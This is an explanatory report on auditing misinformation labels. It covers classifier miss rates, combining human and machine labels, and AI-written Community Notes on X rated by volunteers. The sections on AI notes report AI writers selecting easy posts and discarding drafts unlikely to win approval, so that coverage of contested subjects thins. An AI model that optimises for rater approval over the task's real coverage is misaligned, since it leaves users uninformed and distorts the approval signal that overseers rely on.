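Notes are also an imperfect guide to which posts are false. In a sample of posts from US election day in 2024, Indicator found that 29% of posts with a checkable claim had a displayed note. A third of the displayed notes were on posts with no checkable claim. The sample had only 24 displayed notes, so these figures are rough.

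### Looking for what the labels miss

The usual check on machine labels is to read a sample of flagged items and count how many are right. This measures precision but doesn't show how many items the model missed. The language model in Farahat's study missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it would have passed this check easily because it wrongly flagged less than 1% of the jobs that weren't remote.

The model tended to miss remote work when a long posting mentioned it only once, and long postings were more often for better-paid jobs. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the comparable ones it caught, so an analysis based on its labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Labelling more postings would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kind of posting. A misinformation classifier could similarly miss careful falsehoods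 buried in long articles while catching crude ones.

Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items from every group and having two readers apply a written rule. The readers should not see the outcome under study. When one reader could see salaries, their decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply as when salaries were hidden, although the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. An audit for political bias would also need to hide the poster's party, as far as the text allows.

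Sampling by group matters most for small groups. Suppose a language community writes 2% of a platform's posts, and 5% of the community's posts are false. A random sample of 500 posts from the whole platform would include about ten from this community, and probably no more than one of those would be false. A sample of 500 from the community itself would include about 25 false posts, enough for a rough estimate of the share the classifier misses.

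The main difficulty is still the large number of unflagged posts. In the LinkedIn audit, a reader's judgment of one record could represent 300 records, so a single mistake could noticeably change the result.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Auditors can also combine a few human labels with many cheap machine labels. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 posts and calls 12% of them false. People check a random 500 and find that the model wrongly called 4% of them false and missed another 1% that were false. The model's figure is therefore about 3 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 9%:

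corrected estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label) in the checked sample

Here a label is 1 for false and 0 for accurate. The 500 human labels alone would also give about 9%, but with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.0. The corrected estimate is more precise because the human and machine labels are usually the same, so the differences between them vary less than the labels themselves. Getting the same precision without the machine labels would take about 830 human labels.

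*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by choosing which items people check. The method sends an item to a person more often when the human answer is hard to predict. To correct for this selection, it gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be chosen, so one with a 10% chance counts ten times. Researchers can watch the results come in and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. With ordinary methods, stopping this way would make the margin of error misleading.

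They tested the method on three collections, including one of news misinformation. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide. That was roughly 21% fewer than the best competing method, which needed about 1,100.

The method estimates an average, such as the share of posts that are false, and can't be used to choose which posts to label. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so for the group with 90 wrongly labelled posts at the start of this section, its estimate would approach 19% misinformation when the real share is 10%.

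### When AI drafts and people approve

Community Notes on X combines the two kinds of judgement differently, by having volunteers rate notes that AI has written. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched for evidence with Grok, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write one. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

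| Raters | Average share rating AI notes helpful | Average share rating human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51, and X's algorithm makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human ones.

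Raters saw a modest difference in quality between the AI and human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. AI notes had the largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. These ratings measure approval, and nobody checked whether the notes were accurate.

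The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style regulation of platforms, evaluated all AI-written notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of the 392,451 human ones. Among notes that raters either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

This comparison favours the AI writers because they and the human writers worked on different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, and can skip those where failure seems likely. In Li and Bakker's data, where both worked on the same posts, the same calculation gives approval rates of 92% for the AI writer and 81% for the human writers. The gap is 11 points instead of 20, which suggests that the choice of posts explains a good part of the AI writers' advantage, although these data cover only one AI writer.

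Raters' most common reason for rejecting an AI note was that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 51% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters complained about opinion and bias less often in AI notes than in human notes. They called AI and human notes incorrect equally often, in about 32% of "not helpful" ratings.

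Rating AI notes was a more efficient use of volunteers' time, with 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. R Street Institute assumes that each rating takes a minute and a half, which works out to about 8 hours per displayed AI note and 23 per displayed human note. The institute's estimate that AI writers supplied professional fact-checking worth $577,000 to $3.4 million is less convincing. The middle figure, $1.73 million, values every AI note at an hour of paid work, including the 82% that X had not displayed. Counting only the displayed notes would reduce it to about $313,000.

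### Whether approval removes a model's bias

Raters can block an AI-written note that has a visible error or a partisan tone, especially since people on both sides have to approve it. But they can't approve notes the AI never wrote, and errors that neither side notices can still get through.

Suppose there are 100 false posts about celebrities and 100 about vaccines. Raters approve half of the accurate notes about celebrities but only a tenth of those about vaccines. If an AI writes an accurate note on every post, 50 celebrity notes and 10 vaccine notes appear. If it discards any draft with less than a 20% chance of approval, and predicts these chances correctly, 50 celebrity notes still appear but no vaccine notes do. Human raters approved every displayed note in both cases, but the filter made the coverage more uneven.

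X's own Community Writer filters posts and drafts in a similar way. Miller and colleagues report that it also withdraws notes with poor early ratings, and that X raises an AI writer's daily limit when raters approve of its notes. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day if its displayed notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent notes, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. These rules save raters' time, but they also reward AI writers for avoiding subjects on which raters seldom agree. People can fill some of the gaps. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a displayed note had only human-written notes, and 42% had only AI-written ones.

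Renee DiResta, who has studied rumours over several elections, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and approves its drafts before submitting them. She reports that state and local government websites often block bots, so the program has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. If no reporter covers a county, raters' approval can't make up for the missing evidence. Even an accurate, neutral draft may fail on a partisan subject, as the notes about the Los Angeles vote count did.

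In February 2026, X also launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. Contributors can therefore correct a mistake instead of just voting against it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that the notes generally became more helpful with revision.

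But the AI system also decides which human corrections to use. It adopted, at least in part, 38% of criticisms of sources and 1% of suggestions based on personal values, which may be sensible. The contributors were also more politically polarised than other raters, and 83% of them had already earned the right to write notes.

X publicly displayed only 1.8% of these collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The comparison puts the collaborative notes at a disadvantage, because each revision counts as a separate note and ratings don't carry over between versions. About three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so these posts may also have been harder to write about.

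R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters, with less weight than human ones, to clear the backlog of notes. This would make approval less independent of the drafts. If the model that writes a note and the model that rates it share a mistake, the rater will tend to approve a note containing that mistake.

### The labellers compared

The table combines evidence from different platforms and years, so it shows rough differences, not a ranking. The figures for lay panels use 2020 pay rates.

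| Labeller | Speed | Cost | Coverage | Known bias | What agreement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier or chatbot | Usually seconds to minutes | Low per post | Potentially every post, though some models decline many claims | Errors from training labels and text; weaker performance in some languages | The models may be right or may share a mistake |
| User reports and requests | Often within hours | Almost nothing | Posts that somebody doubts | Partisan reporting; misses rumours that a whole audience believes | Several people doubt the post, perhaps because they coordinated |
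| Lay panel | Hours to a day | About $1 per article for ten headline readers; $16 for 16 people who search | Whatever the organiser assigns | Shared popular mistakes; majorities outvote small groups | Raters share a view, which often matches professionals' on older articles |
| Human-written notes | Median of about 6 hours from writing to a decision, if one comes | Unpaid, with about 908 ratings per displayed note | 3% of AFP's fact-checked posts on Instagram and 20.5% on X, with AI notes included for X | Few notes on contested or hard claims, or in small languages | People who usually disagree found the note helpful |
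| AI-written notes with human approval | About the same as human-written notes | Computing, plus about 304 ratings per displayed note | Posts that users flag, especially those likely to win approval | Needless corrections; gaps in online evidence; raters' preferences | People who usually disagree found the AI's draft helpful |
| Professional fact-checkers | Median of four days for midterm rumours | Often hours or days of paid work | 47% of 135 midterm rumours, but a tiny share of all posts | Preference for claims that are easy to disprove; few languages | Good evidence on outright falsehoods, weaker on half-truths |
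| Subject specialists | Rarely measured | Paid expert time | Claims within their field | Shared professional assumptions | The field's evidence probably supports the verdict |
| Platform moderators | Varies with the queue | Paid work, sometimes with psychological harm | Posts that software or users send them | Unfamiliar languages and missing context | The post breaks a rule, whether or not it is false |

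Fact-checkers can check too few posts to be the only labellers for a large platform, but this matters much less in an audit, which needs only a sample. To compare a classifier's false positive rates for two groups, an auditor could give fact-checkers 500 random posts from each group. If 450 of a group's posts were accurate and the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of them, the margin of error for that group's rate would be about 3 percentage points.

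Having two fact-checkers examine each post would take 2,000 checks. R Street Institute assumes that fact-checkers are paid $55 an hour and that each check takes 20 minutes to two hours, so the total cost would be about $37,000 to $220,000. The fact-checkers would not choose the posts, so their usual preference for easy claims would not affect the sample. Both could still make the same mistake, so the auditor should have specialists recheck some posts, including ones on which the fact-checkers agreed.
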